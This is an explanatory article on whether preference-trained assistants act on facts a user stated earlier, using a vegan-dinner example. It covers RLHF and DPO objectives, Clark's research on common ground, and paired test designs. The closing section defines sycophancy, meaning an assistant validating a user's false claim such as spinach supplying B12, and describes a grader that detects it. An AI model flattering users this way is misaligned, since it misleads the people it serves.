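# Do preference-trained assistants track what a particular user has already said?

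## What it means for an assistant to track what a user has said

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) that its developers have trained further to answer requests. People mention things about themselves as they talk with an assistant over many turns. Suppose a user asks whether oat milk will curdle in hot coffee, and adds that she is vegan. The assistant answers, then drafts an email to her landlord at her request. When she next asks for a quick dinner idea, it gives her a recipe for lemon chicken.

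An intent-tracking failure is a reply that ignores or contradicts something relevant the user has already said. This happens, for example, when a model gives its default answer, the reply it would give if it had been told nothing about the user, to someone who has already ruled that answer out. Lemon chicken is a good suggestion for most people who want a quick dinner, but not for someone who has said she doesn't eat meat. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives a similar example: an assistant may reasonably offer a recipe with animal products when it has no information about the user's diet, but it should change course once she has said she is vegan.

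The word "relevant" matters in that definition. Her diet was not relevant to the email to the landlord, and the chicken would have been fine if she had asked for a dinner her meat-eating brother could cook for himself. In conversation between people, the same skill is called common ground (what the participants take themselves to know and accept together) or audience design (fitting what one says to a particular listener).

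The failure is puzzling because the model still receives her remark. Anthropic's *Working with messages*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes a stateless interface, in which the programmer's software sends the whole conversation again with every new message. The sentence about being vegan is therefore part of the model's context, meaning all the text it takes as input, when it suggests dinner. A programmer could trim old messages from a very long conversation, but this one is six messages long.

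Assistants seem able to find a user's remark even when they fail to act on it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) gave models the chat histories of 50 invented users and tested each of 1,000 preferences twice. One test asked for the fact directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The other set a task where the fact should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. When the user had stated the preference explicitly, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed the direct question 99.0% of the time and the task 37.7% of the time. The newer Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 99.5% and 71.9%.

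Those gaps are hard to apply to the vegan conversation for two reasons. The test's histories averaged about 30,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models divide text into), far more than a chat about coffee and a landlord. Also, a model passed only if a judge, itself a language model, found that its reply reflected the preference better than the same model's reply without the history, so a reply that would have suited the user anyway could count as a failure. Still, if a model can state the fact when asked but then plans without using it, lost information doesn't explain the failure.

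### How developers make an assistant

Developers start with a base model, trained only to predict text, mostly from the web. It has no particular tendency to answer a user. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy.

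In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example requests, pair each with a good reply, and train the model to predict the reply. As Lambert explains, they usually leave the user's words out of the training error, so the model learns to write replies to those words but not the words themselves. In a conversation of several turns, they may train on every assistant reply or only on the last. Either way, the model can learn from a user's remark only if a later reply in the example depends on it. If people in the examples seldom mention their diet before asking for a recipe, the model gets little practice at the vegan case.

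The conversation also needs a form that the model can read. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for open models, stresses that a chat model still continues a single sequence of tokens. A chat template turns a list of messages into this sequence, with special tokens to mark who said what. In the vegan conversation, one marker opens the user's turn, which contains the question about oat milk and the remark about her diet, and another marker closes it. The assistant's answer gets its own pair of markers, as does each later message through the email. The sequence ends with a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. If the programmer omits that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

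Templates traditionally define three roles: system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), user and assistant. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a recent open model, adds a developer role that declares which software tools the model may use. All of these templates attribute the remark about being vegan to the user, but none of the roles marks a remark as still applying two requests later. The model can learn only from its training whether something said in the first turn should affect the third.

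The next stage uses preference judgements. Later developers built on the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. After SFT on about 13,000 prompts, the team had contractors compare several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts and say which they preferred. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. In the last stage, the model wrote replies to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

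In this training method, the replies are judged by people other than the users who will receive them. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their 40 contractors and themselves. A contractor who read the whole vegan conversation would presumably mark the chicken recipe down, but couldn't know to do so after seeing only the request for a quick dinner. Chat made up 8.4% of the requests in their comparison data, against 45.6% for plain text generation, so in 2022 contractors probably saw a single request much more often than a whole conversation.

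RLHF in its usual form also treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode, which ends once the reply is scored. Lambert notes that the reply has no effect on what the next prompt will be. A clarifying question that helps two turns later therefore gets no credit for that help, unless the reward model happens to score such questions well. Ordinary RLHF can still penalise the chicken recipe, because the mistake appears within a single reply, as long as the prompt includes the earlier turns.

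### What preference training optimises

A little algebra shows where the user's remark can enter. Write x for the prompt, which may be the whole dialogue so far, and y for a possible reply. The reward model gives the score r(x,y). To fit it, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a judge prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))].

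Only the difference between the two scores affects this probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a given prompt therefore changes neither the predicted preferences nor the model that training ideally produces. So the vegan user's remark has to raise the reward model's score for a chickpea curry relative to its score for lemon chicken, rather than change both scores equally.

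Reinforcement learning then looks for the model π that maximises, on average over prompts,

E[r(x,y)] − β⁻¹ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and E[r(x,y)] is the average score of its replies. π_base is the model at the start of this stage, which is usually the SFT model rather than the raw base model, despite the subscript. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] over the new model's replies. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model, which keeps the new model near the kinds of reply on which the reward model is accurate.

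The number β sets the size of the penalty on divergence. A larger β makes the penalty smaller, so training pushes the model harder towards reward. This follows Dierking and colleagues, who divide the divergence by β. Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert multiply by β instead, so in their formulas a larger β makes the penalty larger.

The objective has an exact solution if the model can set its probabilities freely for each prompt:

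π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all replies, Z(x), makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call the result π*, the objective equals β⁻¹·log Z(x) − β⁻¹·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, where the divergence is zero, so π* is the solution. Training therefore multiplies each reply's initial probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

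Now compare two replies to the dinner request, a (lemon chicken) and b (chickpea curry). Z(x) cancels, which leaves

π(a|x)/π(b|x) = [π_base(a|x)/π_base(b|x)] · exp(β · [r(x,a) − r(x,b)]).

The user's remark is part of x, which appears in both factors. The first factor includes any use the starting model already made of the remark, and the second includes any use the reward model makes of it. If the reward model scores the two recipes equally, preference training leaves the odds between them as they were after SFT. If it scores the curry higher because the user is vegan, training makes the chicken rarer. If it scores the chicken higher, say for a longer and more appealing write-up, training makes the chicken more likely, and a large enough score gap or β can outweigh the starting model's use of the context. The direction of the change therefore depends on r, since nothing in the objective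 itself favours ignoring the user.

The formula is idealised in two ways. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats it as a kind of Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior, and points out that PPO and similar algorithms optimise only approximations of the objective. The formula also handles each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on requests that don't mention a diet can change the replies to people who do mention one.

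Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward as β⁻¹·log[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model because both replies answer the same prompt, leaving a prediction of the judges' choices that depends only on the model and its starting point. Developers can then train the model directly on pairs of replies, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference training, and the argument about the two recipes applies to both, though for DPO the judges' choices replace the reward model's scores.

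### Two questions that need different evidence

Even if tuned models (models after SFT, preference training or both) fail to track what users have told them, preference training may not be the cause. It is easy to assume that it is, because nearly every assistant in public use has been through preference training.

In an invented example, a base model continues 60 of 100 conversations like the vegan one with a meat recipe, and the number falls to 40 after SFT and 25 after preference training. The finished assistant still fails a quarter of these users, but preference training reduced the failures, and those that remain are left over from earlier stages. Conversely, if preference training raised the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, it would be harmful even though the assistant rarely fails.

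Observing finished assistants can answer only the first question. Feng and colleagues tested finished assistants, and their results are equally compatible with preference training having caused the gap between stating a fact and acting on it, narrowed it, or left it unchanged. To answer the second question, a researcher has to compare a model's behavior on the same conversations before and after preference training, with everything else held fixed.

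The choice of "before" model matters because a raw base model may not reply as expected, so some of its errors come from not yet being an assistant. Comparing a base model with a finished product also includes the effects of every training stage in between. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably than GPT-3 did. This is some evidence that tuning helps with what users say, but InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 by SFT as well as by RLHF. Current recipes have even more stages. *Apertus 1.5* uses SFT, more SFT on long contexts, reinforcement learning, DPO, and a final stage that aligns the model with a written charter, in that order. Some of the reinforcement learning in modern recipes does not involve preferences. Lambert describes stages that reward a model for answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

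In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) examine the effects of SFT and DPO separately. They saved ten versions of a model during SFT and ten more during DPO, and had each version write the supporter's next message in the same emotional-support conversations. They then checked whether the models asked questions and acknowledged what the other person had said at the points where human supporters did. Agreement with the humans showed no trend during SFT and fell during DPO. This links preference training to a change in asking and acknowledging, but an assistant could ask fewer questions and still use every fact it has.

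Dierking and colleagues measured in-context steerability, which is how far information in the context can move a model away from its default answer. This is closer to the vegan case. They trained models towards one side of questions about cultural values, then told them to answer from the other side. The models became steadily worse at this under RLHF and DPO. They also became worse under SFT alone, which uses no preference judgements, so such a loss in a finished assistant is not by itself evidence against preference training.

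## How people keep track of what a partner knows and has said

Calling the lemon chicken a failure assumes some standard for what a competent partner would have done with the user's remark. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people keep track of what a partner knows and has said, mostly by giving pairs a task they can finish only by talking. Much of the later work comes from Herbert Clark of Stanford University and his collaborators.

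The central idea is common ground, a term that Clark's chapter *Common Ground* (1996) traces to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On Stalnaker's account, what a speaker asserts becomes part of the common ground unless the other person rejects it. So if a user says she is vegan and the assistant doesn't object, both can take her diet for granted from then on.

### Saying something does not make it shared

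Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, thought this picture left out a step. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob might be distracted and miss it, hear "She's sleeping", think Ann means Diane, or conclude that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann and Bob would then have different beliefs about what they share, and whatever they said next would build on the mismatch.

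Their model therefore divides a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person produces an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. Both are trying to reach a mutual belief that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion. Grounding is the joint process of reaching that belief, and a grounding act is any move that builds or checks common ground, such as an acknowledgement or a clarifying question.

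Clark and Schaefer take their examples from the London-Lund corpus, a set of casual British conversations that researchers taped in secret. In one, a man asks "how much does Norman get off". His partner says "pardon", the man repeats himself, and the partner says "oh" and answers "only Friday and Monday". Clark and Schaefer say the man succeeded in asking his question only once his partner gave an answer that he let stand, not when he uttered the sentence, as we would normally say. If the partner had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", both would have known that something had gone wrong.

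Listeners can give five main kinds of evidence of understanding, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest. They can keep paying attention, go on to a relevant next contribution, acknowledge with a nod or "uh huh", show what they have understood by paraphrasing it, or repeat the speaker's words exactly. An assistant that answers the oat milk question without mentioning the user's diet has given good evidence that it understood the question and almost none that it understood the remark about diet. "Noted, I'll keep things vegan" would be much better evidence, though the assistant might still suggest a dinner that isn't vegan. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) point out in *Referring as a collaborative process* that a listener who lets the conversation go on signals that she believes she has understood, but she may be mistaken or pretending.

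Continuing the conversation counts as accepting what was just said only if the next contribution is relevant to it. In another recorded conversation, a speaker mentions a pupil from Gordonstoun, a private school, who sticks out from the rest. The listener asks for the boy's name. The speaker moves on to some other pupils without answering, and the listener drops the matter. Clark and Schaefer conclude that the listener tried to ask a question but failed to contribute to the conversation.

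The chicken recipe is harder to explain with this model, because it is a relevant answer to a request for dinner and conflicts only with something the user said two requests earlier. The model describes how an utterance enters the common ground, usually within the next turn or two, but explains much less about whether anyone uses it later.

It does describe what happens when a misunderstanding comes to light. One speaker in the corpus asks who evaluates a property, and the partner names the building society's surveyor. The first speaker says no and explains that the question was about who decides the asking price. Any answer shows how the listener understood the question, which gives the questioner a chance to correct a misunderstanding. The vegan user can also correct the assistant by telling it that she can't eat chicken, but then she is keeping track for both of them.

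If every utterance must be accepted with evidence of understanding, then so must an "uh huh", and the process would never end. Clark and Schaefer answer that people expect weaker evidence at each step. For example, one speaker gives a book's number as "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says thanks and moves on. Researchers who wanted to build the model into computer systems still found it too vague about how much acceptance is enough.

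### What checking costs

How carefully people check that they have understood each other depends partly on what the conversation is for. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator over 70% of the time. A caller who gets one digit wrong has wasted the call, so both sides want strong evidence that the number was heard correctly, while people swapping gossip accept weaker evidence of understanding. By the same reasoning, a partner should take more care to confirm a nut allergy than a dislike of coriander.

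People also try to minimise the total work that both of them do, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Clark and Brennan call this the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why speakers often give a rough description and let the listener help, rather than pausing to compose a perfect one, which might take longer than a rough one plus a question.

How much effort a check takes depends on eight properties of the medium, according to Clark and Brennan. Face-to-face talk has six of them: the two people share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive words as they are produced, can both send signals at once, and take turns in a fixed order. Letters and email have only the other two, which are that the reader can go back over a message and the writer can revise it before sending.

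A typed chat with an assistant falls somewhere between face-to-face conversation and letters. The turns stay in order, earlier messages stay available, and the user can edit before sending, but neither side can nod or say "uh huh" while the other is still composing. Checking that the other side has understood takes half a second in person but a whole message here. Clark and Brennan observe that people try to do more within a turn when changing speakers takes more effort. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people establish understanding in larger instalments in email and letters than in speech. So an assistant that writes a full answer without pausing to check is doing what people also do in writing. The written record should partly make up for the missing checks, since a correspondent who is unsure what the other person said can look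 it up.

### How partners settle on a description

The best-known measurements of grounding come from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat with an opaque screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, an abstract figure made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the matcher's cards in the same order. They could talk freely, and they did the task six times, with a new order each time.

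One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. In the second round, the director called it the person ice skating that has two arms, with a rising tone that invited the matcher to object. By the sixth round, the director said only "The ice skater." Across all pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number of turns they took per figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

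Matchers helped shape the descriptions by asking for more detail, which they did on 36% of placements in the first round. When one director called a figure "the rabbit", for example, the matcher answered with a drawn-out "uh", and the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. The simplest exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher says okay, rose from 18% of placements in the first round to 84% in the last.

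Having fewer cards left does not seem to be the only reason descriptions shrank. As a pair works through a round, fewer cards remain, so it takes less information to pick out the next one, and directors did use fewer words towards the end of a round. But if that were the whole explanation, the drop should have been equally steep in every round. Instead, it was 4.6 words per card position in the first round and 0.4 in the sixth, by which time the pairs had descriptions that worked whatever else was on the table. Some of that flattening is unavoidable, since an eight-word description has little room to shrink. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an older finding that is harder to attribute to the number of cards left. Krauss and Weinheimer found that speakers shortened their descriptions over repeated references only if the listener could talk back.

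According to Galati and Brennan's (2010) summary of work by Brennan and Clark (1996), partners who have settled on a term drop hedges such as "sort of" and adopt each other's words. By using the same term, they signal that they believe they are talking about the same thing and seeing it the same way. Brennan and Clark called such an agreement a conceptual pact, and it is specific to the people who made it. Horton and Gerrig (2005) give the example of a speaker who described a picture to one person as a black bird with spots of white, looking down to the right, and described the same picture to another person as "the firecracker bird".

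People who overhear a pair settle on names for things are at a disadvantage, even if they hear the whole conversation. In a 1989 study that Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list among the successes of the collaborative theory, Schober and Clark had a third person listen in on the card task and try to arrange the same figures. All three were strangers who started with the same information, and the overhearer heard every word. The matchers still arranged the figures more accurately. Overhearers couldn't ask for an explanation when a name such as "the rabbit" puzzled them. Those who started listening after the pair had agreed on short names had more trouble than those who heard the beginning.

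The contractors who judge replies in preference training are in some respects like the overhearers Schober and Clark studied. They cannot ask the user what she meant or whether the reply helped her, although they can reread the conversation, which Schober and Clark's overhearers could not.

### What entitles people to treat something as shared

What it takes for two people to share a fact is hard to define, as Clark and Marshall (1981) show in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*. In their example, Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann sees the correction and later asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. If Bob missed the correction, he will think of the wrong film, so Ann needs to know that Bob knows about the correction.

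Even that isn't enough. Suppose Bob saw the correction first and circled it, and Ann later found his circle, but Bob has no idea that she saw the late edition. He will assume she still means *A Day at the Races*. So Ann needs to know that Bob knows that she knows. Clark and Marshall keep adding pencil marks and mirrors to show that no finite number of steps is safe. Full mutual knowledge of a fact p would then be an endless list:

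A and B both know p, and each knows that the other knows it. A also knows that B knows that A knows p, and so on.

Nobody could check such a list in the second or two it takes to say "the movie at the Roxy". Clark and Marshall call this the mutual knowledge paradox. They argue that people solve it by looking for one piece of evidence that would justify the entire list, an idea they adapt from the philosophers David Lewis and Stephen Schiffer. Suppose Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, and each can see the other looking at it. Each has reason to believe they are in this situation, and can tell from it that the other has reason to believe so too and that there is a candle. Because Ann could work out any line of the list from these facts, she doesn't have to, and can simply remember that she and Bob mutually know about the candle.

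People seldom have evidence of mutual knowledge as strong as a candle on the table that both can see, so they also rely on assumptions. Clark and Marshall distinguish three main sources of mutual knowledge. The first is physical copresence, as with the candle, where Ann need only assume that Bob is rational and is paying attention at the same time as she is. The second is linguistic copresence, where somebody has mentioned the thing in conversation. Ann must then also assume that Bob understood the mention and, if it came earlier, that he can recall it. The third is community membership. If Ann and Bob mutually know that they are both psychiatrists, they can take for granted whatever every psychiatrist knows.

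The vegan user's remark draws on two of these sources. It enters the common ground because she said it, and she relies on her partner to have understood it and to be able to recall it. She need not add that she avoids eggs, because anyone who knows what "vegan" means knows that already. Clark and Marshall make a similar point about a speaker who mentions buying a candle and can then refer to "the wick". They also observe that mutual knowledge from a particular conversation usually matters only briefly, while knowledge based on a shared community lasts. The user mentioned her diet in passing, but it is a lasting fact about her, so a sensible partner would remember it for longer than her wish for something quick.

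People also use what a partner knows and has said to interpret that partner. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argue that listeners assume the speaker chose words from which they, in particular, could work out the meaning. Clark and Murphy call this the design assumption.

In one experiment, a researcher handed Stanford students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan beside his budget director, David Stockman. A separate survey had found that people thought everybody knew Reagan, but not Stockman. The researcher asked some students, "You know who this man is, don't you?" None of them thought he meant Stockman. He asked others, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?" Only two of 20 thought he meant Reagan. Both questions used the words "this man", which fitted either man. The students worked out which one he meant from what each question implied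 about what they were likely to know.

The design assumption changes how one should read the vegan user's last message. On its own, "a quick dinner idea" is underspecified, meaning it leaves out details needed to answer it well. But she had already told her partner about her diet. If she expects it to remember, she has no reason to repeat herself, so her silence doesn't suggest that her diet has stopped mattering, and a partner that considers only the short request has misread it.

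### How reliably people do this

People did well in the card task, making errors on only 2% of placements. But the participants were students with one simple job and about 25 minutes to do it, and the researchers told them about any mistakes after each round. People have done less well at keeping track of what a partner knows in experiments that give one person information the other lacks.

In some experiments, a speaker can see a large triangle and a small one, while the listener can see only the small one. Speakers frequently say "the small triangle", which distinguishes it from a triangle only they can see, though "the triangle" would be enough for the listener. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, proposed that speakers first plan what to say without adapting it to the listener, then check the plan for anything that violates common ground.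 If so, a speaker who is hurried or has too much else to think about will correct less of that plan.

Listeners seem to have a similar difficulty. In two experiments, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tracked listeners' eyes as they followed instructions to move objects, some of which the speaker couldn't see. The speaker wouldn't ask for an object she didn't know was there, so a listener who kept to common ground would ignore the hidden ones. The listeners' eye movements indicated that they considered them anyway, and then had to use what they knew about the speaker's view to correct themselves. Someone who looks at a hidden candle and then picks up the right one has still taken the speaker's view into account, but slightly late.

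Other researchers disputed the delay, as Barr and colleagues (2025) describe in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*. Later studies, including one by Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell in 2003, detected effects of common ground at the earliest moments of comprehension. A more recent proposal is that listeners combine their own view and the speaker's from the start, weighting each according to the situation. Barr and colleagues think this fits poorly with evidence that perspective has little or no effect on lower-level processes, such as how a word activates its entry in memory. The dispute is still open, but much of it concerns fractions of a second. All three accounts allow people to use common ground, and none implies that they use it exclusively.

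In *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997), Keysar points out that a speaker who uses information that both people have might be using it only because she has it herself. To show that common ground matters, an experimenter has to keep the information the same and vary only whether the two people share it. Similarly, an assistant's suggestion of chickpea curry is weak evidence that it tracked the user's diet if it would have suggested curry to anybody.

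Other psychologists have argued that people need no special record of common ground. They propose that talking to a partner brings back memories of earlier conversations with that partner through ordinary memory processes. This would explain why people are fairly good at adapting to each other but sometimes tell the same friend the same story twice.

### Four things a listener has to do

This research suggests four requirements for any listener, human or not. The listener must register what the speaker said as a fact about her, not just as padding around a question. It must keep the fact for as long as it may matter. It must apply the fact to later requests that depend on it, even those that don't mention it. And it must check with the speaker when it is unsure what she meant or whether the fact still holds. Each requirement can show up in what the listener writes, so none of this requires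 settling whether a language model has beliefs, let alone mutual ones.

People and models differ most in how they retain what was said. A person has to remember a remark, while a model usually receives it again word for word with every new message. Clark and Marshall's concern about whether a partner can recall an earlier mention therefore mostly disappears, at least in a short chat, but the model still has to apply the remark. Feng and colleagues found a gap between stating a preference and acting on it. That gap has no close parallel in the card task, where a matcher who remembered which figure was the ice skater had little left to do except find the card.

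These experiments don't tell us how often a person would make the vegan user's mistake. In the card task, each new reference, such as "the ice skater", reminds the matcher of what the pair agreed earlier, but nothing in a request for a quick dinner is a reminder of a remark about oat milk. Most people have at some point made a similar mistake, such as offering meat to a vegetarian friend. The human research supports the four requirements better than it supports any claim that assistants meet them less often than people do.

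The evidence on starting from one's own point of view also applies only partly to the model. The listeners in Keysar and colleagues' experiments had to set aside something they could see but the speaker couldn't. In the vegan conversation, the model has no private view of the user's kitchen, and the remark it needs is already in the conversation. Its default answer is a similar starting point, which information about the user has to correct. But that default comes from training on other people's text and requests, so the eye-tracking results can't show how strong it is or what would weaken it.

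Checking works differently between a user and a model because they don't share the effort. Two people in conversation both get tired of long explanations and needless questions, so both have a reason to keep the total effort down. A model makes no such effort when it writes 600 words, but the user has to read them all and answer any question it asks. We therefore can't use the principle of least collaborative effort to predict when a model will stop to ask, which depends on how its developers trained it.

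## How a failure to use the user's words can be measured

A listener has to register what a speaker says, keep it, apply it where it matters, and check when unsure. A researcher who sees only the lemon chicken recipe can't tell which of these went wrong. Registering and keeping are hard to separate from outside, because the usual evidence for both is that the assistant can repeat the fact when the user asks. Applying, on the other hand, can go wrong in two directions. That leaves four failures to measure:

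- The assistant did not ask. The user hadn't mentioned her diet, the request depended on it, and the assistant guessed.
- It cannot recall the statement. She said she was vegan, but it gets the answer wrong when she asks what she doesn't eat.
- It recalls the statement but does not apply it. It answers that question correctly and still suggests chicken.
- It applies the statement where it does not belong. Her brother wants to use up a chicken, and it gives him a tofu recipe.

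An assistant can also ask too many questions. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) lists "over-probing", or asking a question the user has already answered, as a separate fault. An assistant that makes the vegan user state her diet twice has not tracked what she said, even if its question seems careful.

### Why one score hides the cause

Two assistants could get the same score, each failing on 15 of 100 requests. One ignores the user's diet when she asks about her own dinner, and the other applies it when she asks about her brother's. A stronger reminder of her diet would help the first assistant but make the second worse.

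*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a model uses a user's stated preference only where it belongs. Each item keeps the preference and request the same but changes the situation, so that the preference should guide only one of two replies. In one item, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter, with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. The selectivity score is the rate at which a model uses the preference where it belongs, minus the rate at which it does so where it doesn't belong. A model that always or never applies the preference therefore scores zero. If the test included only situations where the preference belongs, a model that always applied it would get full marks. When the eight models wrote their own replies, they used the preference in both situations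 in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs.

A model can also improve one of these rates by worsening the other. Suppose it scores how strongly each case calls for the user's preference and applies the preference whenever the score passes a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff produces more vegan dinners for the user, but also more for her brother. The model can improve one rate without worsening the other only if its scores separate the two cases better.

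Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, measured the two effects separately in several open models. They had each model label a preference "Apply" or "Suppress" and took its score to be

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress),

where p is the probability the model gives to each label. Telling the model that it would also have to write an answer pushed s towards Apply, but the model still told the two kinds of case apart about as well as before. Subtracting a constant from s, which amounts to raising the cutoff, reduced misplaced use of preferences and kept most of the appropriate use.

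### The paired design

To tell the failures apart, a researcher can test the same statement in four conversations. In the first, the user asks for a dinner suggestion and never mentions her diet. The second is identical except that it includes her remark about what she doesn't eat. In the third, she makes the remark and later asks directly what she doesn't eat. In the fourth, she makes the remark and then asks for a meal for her brother, who wants to use up a chicken. The recall question needs its own conversation because asking it just before the dinner request would bring up her diet again. Feng and colleagues separated their recall and task tests for this reason.

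Suppose a researcher runs each test with 100 differently worded requests and gets these results. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Dinner request, no mention of diet | 60 of 100 replies are vegan |
| Same request, after she says she is vegan | 90 of 100 replies are vegan |
| Direct question about her diet | 99 of 100 answers are correct |
| Meal for her brother, after she says she is vegan | 20 of 100 replies impose her diet on him |

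The assistant suggested a vegan dinner in 90 of 100 replies, but 60 would have been vegan even if the user had said nothing. Only the other 40 could improve, and 30 of them did, or 75%. In general, if a share d of replies fits by default and a share w fits after the user's statement, the repaired share is (w − d)/(1 − d). An assistant that suggests vegan dinners 85 times in 100 by default could also reach 90 by repairing only 5 of the other 15, or a third.

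This calculation assumes that her remark spoiled none of the 60 replies that already suited her. If it fixed 34 replies and spoiled 4, 90 would still suit her, so the researcher should compare the replies request by request. Running each request more than once can also help, because a model's replies to the same request can vary.

Since recall was correct 99 times in 100, forgetting probably explains about one of the ten remaining failures, and the rest are failures to apply what the user said. The correct recall is unlikely to be lucky guessing, because when Feng and colleagues asked their recall questions without any chat history, every model they used got less than 3% right.

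Recall questions are a less reliable guide to application when an assistant keeps a memory of old conversations and looks up only what seems relevant to each new request. A direct question about diet may retrieve the relevant fact when a request for dinner doesn't. Feng and colleagues took 722 cases in which one such system, Mem0, passed the recall question but failed the task. Supplying the original stretch of conversation fixed 30.7% of them, and stating the preference in a plain sentence fixed another 53.0%. In the remaining 16.2%, the model had the plain statement in its context and still did not act on it. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) reports a similar check on a system for long-running dialogue with fictional characters. In 36 of 100 failed replies, the model that wrote the reply never received the necessary fact. In the other 64, it received the fact but didn't use it.

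The brother's 20 vegan meals count as misplaced use because he had a chicken to use up, so few replies would have been vegan without her remark. If he had asked only for a dinner idea, many would have been vegan anyway, and the researcher would also need to repeat his request without her remark.

The two versions of her own dinner request also show when the assistant asks about her diet. It might reasonably ask when she hasn't mentioned it, but has no reason to once she has. The design can't determine how often it should ask in the first version, because that depends on how bad a wrong guess would be for her.

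### What logs, tests and training comparisons can show

Logs of real conversations show that failures occur and what they look like. But a log doesn't show how the assistant would have replied without the user's remark, and it seldom includes a question that tests whether the assistant could recall the remark. A researcher who finds a failure like the lemon chicken in a log therefore can't say much about why it happened.

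Tests supply the missing versions and give a failure rate, but the rate applies only to the conditions tested. In Feng and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-4o recalled preferences almost perfectly when the user had stated them as the main topic of a conversation. Recall fell to 37.2% when the preferences had come up only indirectly in another task, such as polishing an email. A remark about being vegan in a question about oat milk falls somewhere between these two cases.

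A comparison of a model before and after preference training has to measure the default both times. Suppose the invented results above come from the model before training, and that afterwards 80 of 100 dinners are vegan without the remark and 92 with it. The user gets a suitable dinner slightly more often, but the repaired share has fallen from 75% to 60%. A study that reported only the rise from 90 to 92 would miss that training made the default suit her better but reduced the effect of her remark.

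### Using a user's facts is not agreeing with her opinions

Suppose the vegan user adds that she gets all the vitamin B12 she needs from spinach. Spinach is not a source of B12, so a good assistant would correct her while continuing to suggest vegan food. But a measure based only on whether the reply fits what the user said would count the correction as a failure and agreement as good tracking.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy, or excessive agreement, as validating a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. Respecting a genuine preference, such as a vegan diet, doesn't count. The paper's automated grader therefore first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted, contested or a matter of values, and then assesses how far the reply endorses it.

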